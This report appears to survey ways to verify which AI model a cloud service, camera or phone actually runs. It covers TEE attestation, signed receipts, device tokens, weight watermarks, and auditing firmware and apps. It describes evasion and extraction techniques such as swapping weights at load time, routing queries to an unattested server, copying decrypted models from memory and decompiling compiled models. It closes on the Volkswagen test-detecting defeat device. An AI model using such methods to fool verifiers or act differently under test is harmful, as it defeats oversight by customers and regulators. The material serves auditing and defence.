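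Cohere's documentation is less clear about the model. *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that any change to the model changes the measurements. *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the measurements in each register, including the firmware, kernel, disk image, container policy and graphics processor firmware, but none of them is a hash of the weights. Both pages could be right, for example if the weights are inside a disk image that the registers cover. In that case, a customer would see that something had changed but would need more information to tell which model was there before or after. Cohere could publish that information fairly easily, because its *supported models* page lists open-weight families such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS for this service.

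The large consumer services focus on privacy. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers that run Gemini models for features on phones. Google publishes hashes of the application programs on these servers, but its paper doesn't mention hashes of the weights. In June 2026 Apple extended its service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises to publish all the programs for inspection but also doesn't mention hashes of the weights. These services could prove that a question stayed private without telling the phone's owner which version of a model answered it.

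| Design or service | What the measurements cover | Can a customer identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The loader program and the system under it | Not from the loader's measurement |
| NVIDIA's design | Boot chain, drivers and the program that runs the model | Not if the weights arrive after startup |
| Cohere's encrypted service | Firmware, kernel, disk image, container policy and graphics processor | A change should be visible, but there is no separate hash of the weights |
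| Google's Private AI Compute | Server programs | Google's paper describes no way to do so |
| Tinfoil | Firmware, kernel, configuration and root hash of the weights | Yes for public weights; for private ones, only whether they have changed |

### Tying one answer to one model

A report about a server doesn't mention any particular answer. If the server holds several models, or if a customer later disputes a reply, the customer needs a record that connects the two. A program inside a TEE can produce one by hashing its weights at startup and then signing three hashes for each reply:

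receipt = Sign(H(weights), H(question), H(answer))

Changing any of the three would invalidate the signature. In 2024, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues tested this kind of record in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, using a small model that sorts pictures into ten classes. In runs of 100 pictures, the model's calculations took 70.1 milliseconds on average and producing the proof took 6.6 milliseconds. Starting the protected environment took 32 seconds, but this was needed only once. The model is closer in size to a camera's person detector than to a language model. Duddu and He have since built attestations that let several parties verify what a language model did with their data and questions.

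The commercial services offer something similar but weaker. Every reply from Cohere's encrypted service comes with a certificate for the environment that produced it, which the customer can keep. Tinfoil's router adds the name of the server that answered. With either record, the customer still has to work out from the environment which weights were used.

Other researchers want to avoid special hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a TEE makes the customer trust the chip vendor instead, and dismisses an ordinary signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A customer could repeat the calculation, but this requires the weights, which a company selling access to a private model won't share.

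A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider prove that it did the calculation correctly while keeping the weights secret, but producing one is still slow. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient known earlier system needed 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as a normal server needs to process the prompt. That system proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers. A server that uses ordinary rounding can drift away from this version on long texts, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof.

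*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower overhead for a different method. The provider ties each calculation to a cryptographic commitment, a short value that stops matching if anyone tampers with the calculation. With the language model LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's time, and checking took the customer 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. The customer can check without a powerful graphics processor or a second run. But a commitment, like a hash, identifies a model only if the customer knows which weights it belongs to.

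Attestation can also show which weights a safety test was run on. A second post by Tinfoil (2026) describes work with Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, on testing a company's private model inside a TEE. The auditor supplies the test, the company supplies the weights, and both get proof of what ran, while the weights never leave the TEE. If a public service later attested the same root hash, its customers would know that the auditor had tested the model they were using. The teddy bears have no such link between test and model, and their makers can switch models after a test.

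### From a valid report to a particular answer

Suppose the owner asks the camera's app whether anyone came to the door and gets a reply. The brand's software has checked the server's report and found every signature valid. To conclude that version 2.3 of the contractor's model wrote the reply, the brand also needs to know several things that valid signatures don't establish.

The signing keys have to be secure, because anyone who steals one can forge reports. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the risks of their design. Researchers have defeated some of the hardware protections, so a verifier should also reject processors that lack the maker's current security fixes.

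Who controls the keys also matters. Google runs its models on its own processors, installs the attestation keys in the factory and compares the measurements with internal reference values. This can protect customers against an intruder or a rogue employee, but it does little for a customer who doubts Google itself, since Google fills nearly every role. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless vendor could not fool Apple alone.

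The brand should be most suspicious of what the measurements leave out. Breaking a processor's protections takes skill and often physical access, but a loader that fetches unmeasured weights can run any model without breaking them. The measurements also have to cover any adapter, as well as the weights. If the app sends the brand's system prompt with each question, the server's report won't include that prompt.

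A complete measurement identifies a model only when someone can match it to a known one. If the contractor faithfully attests a root hash and publishes the same hash as "home-security-assistant 2.3", the brand learns only that the two match. Outsiders can calculate the hash of an open-weight model themselves. To check the program around the model, they need source code that always compiles to exactly the same file, so that they can rebuild it and compare. Cohere and Tinfoil both publish code for this purpose, although Cohere's *Security Model* notes that some low-level firmware from hardware and cloud companies remains closed. There is also no settled format for publishing reference values. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the proposed one as a draft in March 2026.

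The server could also change after the measurement. The hash tree checks the weights as they leave the disk, but nothing checks them again in memory. The TEE keeps outsiders away from that memory, but it can't prevent the program inside from changing its own weights through a flaw or a built-in command to load another model. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack by the security firm's researchers that swaps a model's weights while a program is loading it. A program's hash doesn't show whether it has such a flaw or command, so somebody has to read the code and confirm that it can load only the measured weights.

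Finally, the reply has to come from the machine that produced the report. A dishonest contractor could keep one properly configured server to answer the verifier's challenges and send the owners' questions to a cheaper one. Cohere and Tinfoil prevent this by creating a key pair inside the TEE and including the public key in the signed report. The customer's software encrypts each question with that key, so only the attested machine can read it. If the machine is a router, as at Tinfoil, it has to verify the next machine in the same way, and it has to be possible to confirm from its code that it doesn't send easy questions elsewhere.

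If all of this holds, the brand can reasonably say which weights produced the reply. The owner has less assurance if the app sends questions to the brand's own server first, because the brand could verify the contractor's model and then answer with a different one. To rule that out, the app on the owner's phone would have to check the report itself and encrypt the question so that only the attested server can read it.

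## Attestation on phones, appliances and other small devices

The camera's person detector is harder to attest than its language model because the detector runs on a cheap chip in the owner's garage. Memory is one constraint. In *VECODI* (2026), Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a small Arm chip with 64 KB of protected memory, too little for their 76 KB image classifier. Phones have more, but according to *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), TEEs on Arm devices typically offer only 10 to 32 MB, and even a small language model needs hundreds of megabytes. Huang and colleagues found that phones still lack a widely adopted system for running models inside a TEE.

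Anyone can also buy a camera and open it. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber et al., 2026) describes attackers who read a device's storage, connect to its debugging ports, or work out its keys and weights from its power use and radio emissions. A TEE mainly protects against hostile software, and some physical attacks defeat it. An attacker who extracts a camera's key can impersonate only that camera if the key is unique, but the whole product line if every camera shares it.

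A camera may also spend months offline and stay in use for ten years, perhaps longer than its maker stays in business. It often contains parts from several suppliers, such as a main processor from one company and an AI accelerator from another. Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the main processor doesn't show what the accelerator has loaded.

### Identity, isolation and tokens

A device can have a trustworthy identity without a separate security chip. In a widely used scheme called DICE, the factory gives each processor a unique secret that only the first code to run can read. As in measured boot, that code hashes the next piece of software. It then mixes the hash with the secret and passes on only the mixture:

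next secret = H(current secret || H(next software))

Each later stage does the same. The device derives its signing keys from these secrets, so tampered software gets a key the maker would not recognise. A legitimate update also changes the key, so designers usually keep one early stage unchanged and have it certify the new keys.

Many Arm processors also have a security feature called TrustZone, which serves as their TEE. It divides the processor into an ordinary side, which runs the apps and usually the model, and a secure side, which holds the keys. Ordinary software can call the secure side's functions only through fixed entry points.

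The device then needs a format for its report. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a signed message made up of claims about a device. A minimal one for the camera might contain:

```json
{
  "eat_nonce": "(random value from the verifier)",
  "ueid": "(serial number of this camera)",
  "oemid": "(number of the camera brand)",
  "swname": "Camera firmware",
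  "swversion": "5.1"
}
```

This token contains nothing about the person detector. The standard doesn't make any claim compulsory, but makers can add their own. An accelerator with its own keys can also supply a token that goes inside the camera's. The standard sets no minimum level of security, so one device may sign its tokens in a well-protected chip while another relies on simple software defences. A buyer who learns that a camera "supports attestation tokens" therefore still has to ask what the tokens contain and what protects the signing key. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) specifies a version for devices that follow Arm's security specifications.

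### A separate token for the model

*Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* (2024) proposes a second token just for the model. The chip maker usually supplies the software that writes the device token and doesn't intend device makers to modify it, so adding the model there would be difficult. The two tokens work as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a random challenge.
2. The chip's secure software writes a token about the device and its firmware, and signs it with a key from the chip maker.
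3. The device puts a hash of that token into the model token, along with the challenge. This stops anyone from pairing one device's model token with another's device token.
4. The device signs the model token with a key that the device maker installed.

The model token lists the model's identifier, version, publisher, hash, training dataset, accuracy and date of last update. The maker writes most of this in advance, and the device adds only two hashes and the signature. The publisher's name is therefore still a supplier's declaration, even though a chip has signed it.

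The researchers tested the design on an STM32H573 development board with 2 MB of storage, using small models that listen for abnormal machine sounds. The device produced both tokens in 27.8 milliseconds, and their combined size was 1,084 bytes. In that test, though, it used a model hash stored at the factory, which would not change if someone later altered the model. When the device hashed the model on request and also described its architecture, attestation took up to six times as long as the 15 to 20 milliseconds the researchers assume for one prediction.

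The ordinary application passes the model to the secure side in 12 KB pieces for hashing. The board checks that application at startup, but an attacker who took it over afterwards could send the approved model for hashing while running a different one. Oesch and colleagues warn more generally that a hash from an untrusted application proves little.

### Linking a prediction to the model

Even an honest hash describes one moment, and the device could use a different model for its next prediction. Kiri and colleagues address this by having the chip sign each result. Their design, VECODI, runs the model in ordinary memory that the secure side temporarily seals off:

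1. The secure side checks the program and model against values that the model's provider installed. It decrypts any secret layers and blocks other software from that memory.
2. It switches off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor, and starts the program.
3. The program reads the sensor itself, runs the model and returns a label.
4. The secure side seals the memory again and signs a statement covering the program, the model's identifier, a counter and the label.

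The verifier doesn't need to see the picture, which matters if the camera is in somebody's home. The researchers built a working image classifier on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board that received pictures from a camera interface.

In the main speed test, isolation added only 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1.16 seconds, or 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, about 20% of the run. Kiri and colleagues leave this out of the overhead because any design that signs its results would take the same time to do so. A busy camera could save time by signing only its alerts. The processor can't do anything else while interrupts are off, and a second is a long time for a camera that has to record video. The design doesn't defend against physical attacks, and its security tests tried only one example of each type of attack.

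### A watermark in the weights

Language models are too large for this chip, and hashing them repeatedly on a phone is slow. Zhang and colleagues instead hide a watermark in each layer of the model, and software in the phone's TEE checks a few layers at a time.

To create the watermark, the device vendor runs a set of secret texts through the model and records the numbers that enter each layer. It then slightly adjusts each layer's weights, together with a secret grid of numbers, so that combining the layer's output with the grid gives a chosen string of about 20 bits. Because the vendor has saved each layer's input, the TEE can check any layer without running the rest of the model.

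While the model generates text, a timer in the TEE starts a check every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The TEE randomly chooses layers, two to six depending on the model, copies them in and decodes their bits. If any bit is wrong, the device resets.

If an attacker has altered t of a model's n layers, and each round checks k layers, the chance of escaping r rounds is

P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]^r

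where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. Zhang and colleagues calculate this for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with four of them altered and four checked per round. The attacker escapes one round with a probability of 0.61, but ten rounds with a probability of only 0.0071. By the same formula, an attacker who altered a single layer would escape ten rounds 31% of the time.

The researchers tested AttestLLM on an eight-core Arm board with 16 GB of memory, running Android 13. They gave the TEE 512 MB, using a newer method that isn't limited to TrustZone's small memory. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 with 1 to 15 billion weights. All the watermarked models passed, and none of the unmarked ones did. The watermark had little effect on the quality of the models' text.

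The checks added 8% to 9% to the time per token and about 7% to the energy. The paper reports that these overheads are 62 times lower for time and 30 times lower for energy than with the best earlier hardware protection. This comparison is with running the entire model inside the TEE piece by piece, which made it several times slower, and not with DeepAttest, an earlier watermark system built for Intel chips and much smaller models. The energy saving depends on the number format. On the paper's averages, the energy overhead is about 12 times lower for 4-bit models and 35 times lower for 8-bit ones.

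A match is weaker evidence than a matching hash, because 20 bits can't reflect every possible change to a layer with millions of weights. The design also relies on the phone's operating system to report which memory the model occupies, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could undermine the check.

### Checking a model with one calculation

*TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) checks the model by asking for the result of a single calculation. But a model with fixed weights gives the same result for the same input, so an attacker with a clean copy could work out the answers in advance.

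To prevent this, the verifier sends the device's TEE a random seed and one token of text. The TEE uses the seed to pick several hundred weights and changes them. The device runs the altered model once, and the TEE hashes and signs the output probabilities and the numbers from the last hidden layer. The verifier makes the same changes to its own clean copy and compares the hashes. Afterwards the device reverses the changes.

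For example, the four-weight model from earlier has weights of 0.73, -0.41, 1.27 and 0.05. Suppose the seed adds 0.10 to the first weight and subtracts 0.20 from the third. With inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the clean model gives 1.54. If an attacker has raised the last weight to 0.35, the device gives 1.84 and fails the check. But with inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, both versions give 1.49, so the check misses the change.

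Small changes to real models can also go undetected. When the researchers flipped one random bit in RoBERTa or GPT-2 Medium, a single check detected the change about 70% of the time. Once they had flipped seven, it detected the change every time. It also detected all the deliberate attacks they tried, including one that ruined GPT-2 Medium by flipping one carefully chosen bit. A complete hash would have detected all of these changes but taken longer.

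TrustSeed's speed advantage over hashing the whole model depends on the machine. TrustSeed was up to 127 times as fast for GPT-2 XL on a desktop-class computer with a powerful graphics card, and between 7 and 30 times as fast on two Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and similar devices. Even these boards are far more powerful than a typical camera chip, and the models tested date from 2019.

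The verifier needs a complete copy of the model and must reproduce the device's rounding exactly, since any difference would change the hash. An attacker could also keep a clean copy on the device and copy the temporary changes onto it. Alsharkawy and colleagues expect this to take too long to meet a deadline, but a deadline is hard to set for a camera on an unreliable home network.

### What customers and regulators would need

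All four designs mainly serve the company that supplies the model or the device.

| Design | Who can check the model | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Secure TinyML on Edge Devices* | Somebody who already knows the model's hash | A value derived from that hash, and the makers' public keys |
| VECODI | A verifier working with the model's provider | The provider's identifiers and the current counter |
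| AttestLLM | The vendor's software inside the device | The secret watermark keys |
| TrustSeed | The model's owner | A complete copy of the model |

In the tiny-model design, the device produces a token only if the requester proves that it knows a value derived from the model's hash. This keeps strangers from flooding the device with requests, but a customer who wants to find out which model is inside can't get a token either. In VECODI, the provider decides who may run the model and how many times, partly to stop people from copying it by querying it repeatedly. AttestLLM gives the owner no signed report to show to anyone else.

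A customer or regulator would first need public reference values. The brand could publish the expected hash of each detector for every firmware version, but the device would have to report an ordinary hash to match. When the tiny-model design hashes the model on request, it adds a random number to the weights, so the result won't match a published hash and the verifier needs the model file itself. The lack of a settled format for reference values is a problem here too, and Trzupek's *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* calls for one that covers weights and adapters. Trzupek works for DigiCert, which sells attestation services and would benefit from such a standard.

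Inspectors would need the right to query devices, which a regulator could provide by requiring every camera to answer its owner's request with the name and hash of each model it contains. An inspector could then check a product line by buying ten cameras and querying them, without contacting any other owners. This would show what shops are selling, although cameras already in homes might contain different models.

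Querying cameras in homes would raise privacy problems. Tokens can include a permanent serial number and a location, so a database of tokens could show who owns each camera and where it is. Lundblade and colleagues allow a verifier to protect privacy by changing the claims it forwards, so an independent verifier could remove the serial number and tell the regulator only that a camera runs an approved detector. The owner would have to trust the verifier to delete the rest. Giving thousands of cameras the same key would hide individual owners without requiring that trust, but would bring back the danger of one stolen key.

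### Locking owners out

Many people object to attestation because it can help companies control devices they have already sold. Some banking apps, for example, won't run on phones whose owners have installed a different operating system. A camera brand could refuse to connect a camera whose owner had replaced its person detector, even with a better one. If the brand went out of business, a camera that accepted only the brand's AI models could never get another model.

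AttestLLM supports this objection. Zhang and colleagues present the system as a way to protect the vendor's intellectual property, with resellers as the likely attackers. But an owner who installed their own model would trigger the same reset as a reseller who installed a dangerous one.

The vendor has some good reasons for the check. A buyer of a second-hand phone would want to know if a previous owner had tampered with its assistant, and customers may blame the vendor for what an unauthorised model does. These reasons justify telling the owner that the model has changed, but not preventing the owner from changing it.

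A fairer design would let owners approve their own models. The device would then report "model chosen by owner" and keep working. Other companies could still reject the device, so this wouldn't fully answer the objection. Lawmakers would have to decide when that is reasonable. A hospital has a strong case for rejecting an altered diagnostic model. A camera brand has little reason to block all recordings because the owner replaced the person detector.

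Shutting a device down can also be dangerous. Trzupek gives the example of an MRI scanner that loses its diagnostic model while a patient is inside, and recommends running checks at startup and between procedures and having a safe fallback mode. Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a properly working heart monitor after a false alarm can do as much harm as an attack.

### The camera over its lifetime

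Suppose the brand's next camera has a protected key and produces separate tokens for the device and each model. In June the brand releases firmware 5.2 with a new person detector. It has to publish the new reference values before any camera installs the update, or correctly updated cameras will fail attestation. It also has to keep the values for 5.1, because some owners will update late.

After a faulty update, the camera may still load the old detector. The token will show this only if the camera hashes the file it loads, because a hash stored during installation would match the new detector.

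In August the owner turns on parcel detection, and the camera downloads another model. Because this file arrives after startup, the camera has to hash it before loading it and add the hash to the next token. Oesch and colleagues recommend an approved manifest for each device, covering its model, preprocessing, runtime and accelerator settings. This camera's manifest would need an entry for every optional model so that the verifier could distinguish a legitimate download from an intruder's.

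The owner then takes the camera to a holiday cottage with no internet connection and leaves it there for a year. The camera can't receive new challenges, so nobody can check it remotely. The detector should keep working anyway, since a camera that needed a connection to its maker would be useless there. A VECODI-style limit on the number of runs would be a problem, because at one picture a second the camera would need permission for about 31.5 million runs for the year.

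When the camera reconnects, it can answer a challenge and prove what it has loaded at that moment. If the brand has kept its old reference values, the verifier can identify the firmware as genuine but out of date. If the brand has deleted them, the verifier can't distinguish the camera from one that somebody has tampered with. Some certificates may also have expired. The new token doesn't show which model produced an alert in the cottage last winter. To show that, the camera would have needed to sign each alert at the time and save the record.

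### Devices that can never attest

Many cameras already in use have no protected key, and an update cannot add one that was protected from the start. The brand can send them an update that hashes the detector and reports the result, but an attacker who controls the camera can change that software to report any hash.

Trzupek describes the same problem with medical scanners that hospitals bought years ago. Some have a basic security chip that can measure the software as it starts. For those without one, Trzupek suggests using the identity certificate the maker installed at the factory, but acknowledges that this proves only "file state". It could show that a stored file matches the approved one, but not that the scanner is running it.

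Owners of such devices can still run simple tests. Oesch and colleagues suggest sending devices occasional inputs with known correct answers. The camera's owner could hold up printed pictures and check which ones trigger an alert. A wrong result would show that something had changed, but a right one would be only weak evidence that nothing had, because another model could give the same answers and a compromised device might detect the test.

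A regulator could require protected keys in new products, but a camera sold without one this year may still be in use in 2036. To find out which model it contains, someone will have to copy and examine its firmware.

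## Finding models by examining firmware and apps

An auditor can buy a camera, copy its software and search the copy for AI models without the brand's help. This works on old devices that can't attest, and the auditor doesn't have to trust anyone's inventory. But the search covers only what is stored on the device, and the product may also use models stored elsewhere.

### Getting a copy

The easiest source of camera firmware is the update file, if the brand offers it for download and hasn't encrypted it. Otherwise the auditor has to read the memory of a real unit. Felix Domke did this in 2015 with the computer that controls a Volkswagen diesel engine. According to Hackaday (2015), Domke bought a second unit cheaply online, powered it on a workbench and used a bug in its firmware to copy all 2 MB of memory.

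Phone apps usually take less work to examine. An Android app arrives as a single archive, which free tools unpack into code, libraries and other files. iPhone apps are harder to collect. For *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023), Hu, Huang and colleagues wrote scripts that logged in with an Apple account and downloaded free apps as a person would. Apple's firmware images, which contain the iPhone's operating system, are publicly available.

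To find out whether a unit has the model it should have, an auditor needs both the update file the maker released and a copy of the unit's memory, which shows what the unit held when the copy was made.

### Searching the copy

The auditor can start with file names and folders. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models in Android apps are in one of two standard folders, and many have an extension such as .tflite. But developers can name files as they like. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) checked 100 apps by hand for *Mind Your Weight(s)* and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention. One model was called "3_class_model", with no extension. The most common extension on both Google Play and a large Chinese app store was .bin, which programmers use for all sorts of data.

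To filter out false positives, Wei and colleagues try to load each candidate file as a model. Any file that loads is a model, but some models fail to load because they are encrypted or in an unusual format.

A model also needs a runtime, and runtimes are easier to recognise. Their libraries contain fixed text, such as "TF_AllocateTensor" in Google's TensorFlow. An auditor who finds such a library knows that the developer at least prepared the product to run a model. Sun and colleagues built a tool that searches for such text and tested it on 219 apps with models and 219 without. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the apps with models, because they used runtimes that weren't on the tool's list. Failing to find a known runtime is therefore weak evidence that a product contains no model, especially for a camera whose component maker wrote its own runtime.

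A model file's metadata may give its author, its version, the software that converted it and the labels the model can produce. If a model from a camera takes in a small picture and returns "person" or "no person", it is very probably the camera's person detector. The author and version are less certain, because somebody typed them in and somebody else could have changed or deleted them.

The last step is to hash the file and compare it with the hashes of known models. A match identifies the exact file. If there is no match, the component maker may still have repackaged or quantized a public model, so the auditor has to compare the structure and weights themselves, which can work well. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues describes attacks on Android apps that began by matching an app's model to a similar public one on structure and weights. The attackers wanted a public model to practise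 on, but an auditor could use the same match to identify the probable parent of the app's model.

Hashes can identify copies of a model even when the file is encrypted. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted model, which checks whether a camera is looking at a live face, in 81 apps. If the model had a flaw, an investigator could list those apps by matching hashes, without decrypting anything. This works only because the supplier didn't encrypt each customer's copy separately.

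### Six years of searching phone apps

Most of these techniques come from research on model theft. Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores to learn how easily a competitor could steal a model. They found models in 1,468 apps (about 3%). In 602 of these (41%), the models were unprotected, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

To decide which models had protection, the researchers measured how evenly each file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. The measure is called entropy:

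H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. A file that contains only two values, equally often, has an entropy of 1. A file that uses all 256 equally often has the maximum, 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, while encryption makes a file look random and pushes the score almost to 8. The researchers set the threshold at 7.99. Compression also raises entropy, so they had to rule out compressed files separately.

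Encryption at rest doesn't protect a model while it runs, because the runtime needs the decrypted weights. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models on their own phones, watched for the decrypted model to appear in memory, and copied it. This worked for 66% of the protected apps they attacked. The 18 distinct models they recovered appeared in 347 apps.

Hu and colleagues extended the search to iPhones and found 1,883 models in 334 of 2,907 apps. The researchers had added apps that they expected to contain models, so that share overstates how common models were. Of the 2,312 top-rated free apps, 190 (about 8%) had models. Half of the apps with models had no more than two, but one photo editor had 160. The same app often used different models on iPhones and Android phones, so an audit of one version doesn't cover the other.

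By 2025 many apps were using models through online services instead of storing them. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for any trace of AI, including the web addresses of AI services. The researchers extracted the names of each app's components and asked a language model, GPT-3.5, what each component did and whether it was AI. This method flagged 1,366 of 3,819 sampled Android apps as using AI, compared with 603 for an earlier tool that relied on fixed rules. The researchers checked 86 of the apps that only the new method had flagged and confirmed that 83 used AI.

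The other 2,453 apps may also use AI, because the researchers chose all 3,819 for store descriptions that suggested it. Some may reach a model through the developer's own server, whose address looks like any other. Some have scrambled component names, a common defence against copying, and others may exaggerate their use of AI. The tool also identifies a capability, such as object detection, but not necessarily the model that provides it.

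Copying decrypted models from memory has become less reliable since 2020. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, tried Sun's method on several apps and could not get usable copies of nearly half the encrypted models. Some developers had written their own decryption routines, which the method didn't recognise. In other cases the recovered model lacked the description of its inputs and outputs. The 2026 survey still lists custom encryption as an open problem in model extraction. It also describes newer defences that scramble a model's structure. One, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%. Another, CustomDLCoder, replaces the model file with generated program code, so a search for model files doesn't find it.

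The 41% figure is out of date, and developers now have better tools for hiding models. These tools help companies that fear theft, but they also make auditing harder, because an auditor needs the same access as a thief.

### A census of Apple's own models

App studies miss the operating system's own models, such as the speech recogniser the camera app relies on. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues published a census of Apple's operating-system models, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, in November 2026. They collected 1,137 "artifacts" from six sets of Apple software and two devices. An artifact could be a complete model file, a compiled bundle (a folder with a model in the form the device runs) or a loose file of weights.

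| Source | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Test device: a virtual iPhone with iOS 26.1 | 463 |
| iPadOS 26.0.1 | 253 |
| iOS 26.0 | 248 |
| tvOS 26.6 | 102 |
| An iPhone X with iOS 16.7 | 30 |
| Additional files from iOS 26.1 | 19 |
| macOS 26.5 | 17 |
| iOS 12.5.8 | 5 |

The total counts copies, so a model that Apple ships on both iPhones and iPads appears at least twice. It also undercounts models on the Mac, because it leaves out 361 compiled bundles that the researchers found on their own Mac.

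The researchers found 320 model files on the test iPhone after setting aside loose weights and some duplicates. This is the closest figure to a count of the models on the phone. The largest groups were for speech (32), ranking search results (27) and managing power (22). Others sort text messages, recognise sounds or suggest contacts. The researchers could not assign 54 of the 320 files to any group, so even a complete list of files can leave an auditor unsure what some of them are for.

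The researchers had "jailbroken" the virtual iPhone, removing Apple's restrictions to get full access to its files. This access was useful because Apple delivers some models separately from the operating system. Some arrive on demand, and others belong to experiments in which different phones get different variants. Two iPhones with the same version of iOS may therefore hold different models, and Apple's firmware image alone won't show which models a particular phone has.

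#### Opening the bundles

Apple publishes no tool that turns a compiled bundle back into an editable model. Agyemang and colleagues wrote a converter that recovers the model's program and weights, repackages them and checks that the result loads and makes a prediction. It worked on 73 of the 276 bundles they examined on the test device and 82 of the 579 from firmware, or 155 in all.

Most of the other bundles weren't locked, even though those rates look low. On the test device, 163 lacked the program text that the converter needs and worked only through Apple's own runtime. The researchers found no encryption in any type of weights file that their software recognised, and 368 of the 1,137 artifacts contained learned numbers that anyone with the file could read. They also saw no check of the weights when a model runs. Apple instead seals the whole system volume and verifies the seal when the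 device starts.

An auditor can find identical bundles by comparing their hashes, without opening them. In the census, all 22 of the uncompiled model files in iPadOS 26.0.1 were bit-for-bit identical to files in iOS 26.0. Of the 100 bundles in tvOS, 51 were identical to bundles elsewhere in the collection, and 33 more had identical metadata. Ten existed only on Apple TV.

The remaining six shared a name with a model on another platform but didn't match it. Three had identical weights files and differed only in an internal build token. The fourth was a newer version that stored its weights with more bits. The fifth, highlights_scorer, was a different model under the same name, and the sixth lacked some supporting files. Comparing names would have counted all six as matches, while comparing whole bundles would have counted none. To tell these cases apart, the researchers had to hash the weights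 separately and read the metadata.

All 166 bundles in Apple's newer program format contained a build token and details of the software that had compiled the model. Each token is unique to a build, so an auditor who finds the same token in two products can conclude that both models came from the same build. But only Apple can look up what a token refers to, and Apple could remove the tokens from future releases.

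### When the model has become machine code

Some manufacturers compile a model into an ordinary program for a particular chip. The product then has no separate model file, and the model's weights are stored among the program's other data, in whatever order works best for that chip. The camera's sealed library might well contain its person detector in this form.

A decompiler tries to reverse the process. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, describe one that works in four steps:

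1. Standard reverse-engineering software splits the program into functions, most of which carry out one operation of the model.
2. A language model reads the code of these functions and helps to identify each operation, such as adding two sets of numbers or picking the largest.
3. The decompiler works out each operation's settings.
4. It runs the program on an arbitrary input and records which memory each function reads and writes. This reveals how the operations connect and where the weights are.

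The third step is often plain arithmetic. An image filter moves across a picture in steps of S pixels, after the program has added P pixels of padding to each edge. If the picture is I pixels high and the filter K pixels high, the output height is

O = ⌊(I + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose the code shows an input of 28, an output of 14 and a filter of 3. The decompiler tries small values in turn. A step of 1 never gives 14. A step of 2 gives 13 without padding and 14 with one pixel of padding, so the settings are 2 and 1.

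Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 well-known models. For the 88 programs that used ordinary weights, it identified 99.22% of operations correctly with one compiler and 97.62% with the other. After the researchers corrected the errors, some by hand, the recovered models gave the same answers as the programs on nearly every test, usually of 500 inputs. In the one exception they mention, the recovered model and the program disagreed on 3.6% of inputs, apparently because of rounding during compilation.

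Quantized programs were harder to decompile. The decompiler could read the whole-number weights but not always the scales that convert them back, so it estimated the missing scales by querying the program with sample pictures. Across eight such programs, the recovered model's top prediction matched the original's 72% of the time on average and 26.4% in the worst case.

If the recovered weights are ordinary ones, an auditor can put them back in their standard order and compare them with a public model's. If they are quantized, the recovered model is only an approximation. An auditor who already suspects a particular public model might do better to compile that model the same way and compare the two programs.

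NeuroDeX has been tested only on vision models, the kind cameras use. But it supports two openly available compilers, and a camera's chip may need its manufacturer's proprietary compiler. The auditor must also be able to run the program and observe its memory. Deliberately scrambling the code could defeat the method, although Li and colleagues say the compilers they studied don't directly offer a way to do this.

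### Models that the copy doesn't contain

A product can download its model after the customer buys it. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained a runtime but no model, and inferred that these apps download one later. They couldn't run tens of thousands of apps to check, but an auditor examining a single camera can turn on every feature, wait for the downloads and copy the memory again, though the result may be out of date a week later.

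A remote model leaves even less evidence in firmware and apps. Of the 11,081 AI components that Liu and colleagues found, only 120 were web requests. An address such as api.openai.com identifies a supplier but not a model, and a model name in the request, like the one in Cursor's, is only a label. If the camera's app contacts the brand's server, which then contacts the contractor, the auditor finds only the brand's address.

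The iOS image contains text message filtering models for several regions, so a list of its files doesn't show which one filters a particular owner's messages. Apple's filter uses a nine-layer network for Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese, but a different type of network, with 21 layers, for American English. Agyemang and colleagues recovered the American network but not the component that converts messages into its numerical input. In an early session, one Brazilian model wouldn't load on the test device until a missing file was downloaded.

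### The diesel precedent

Examiners have already used firmware to expose what manufacturers hid from regulators. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", software that recognises an official emissions test and makes the car run more cleanly during it. The cars had passed because the software could recognise the standard conditions under which regulators measured exhaust.

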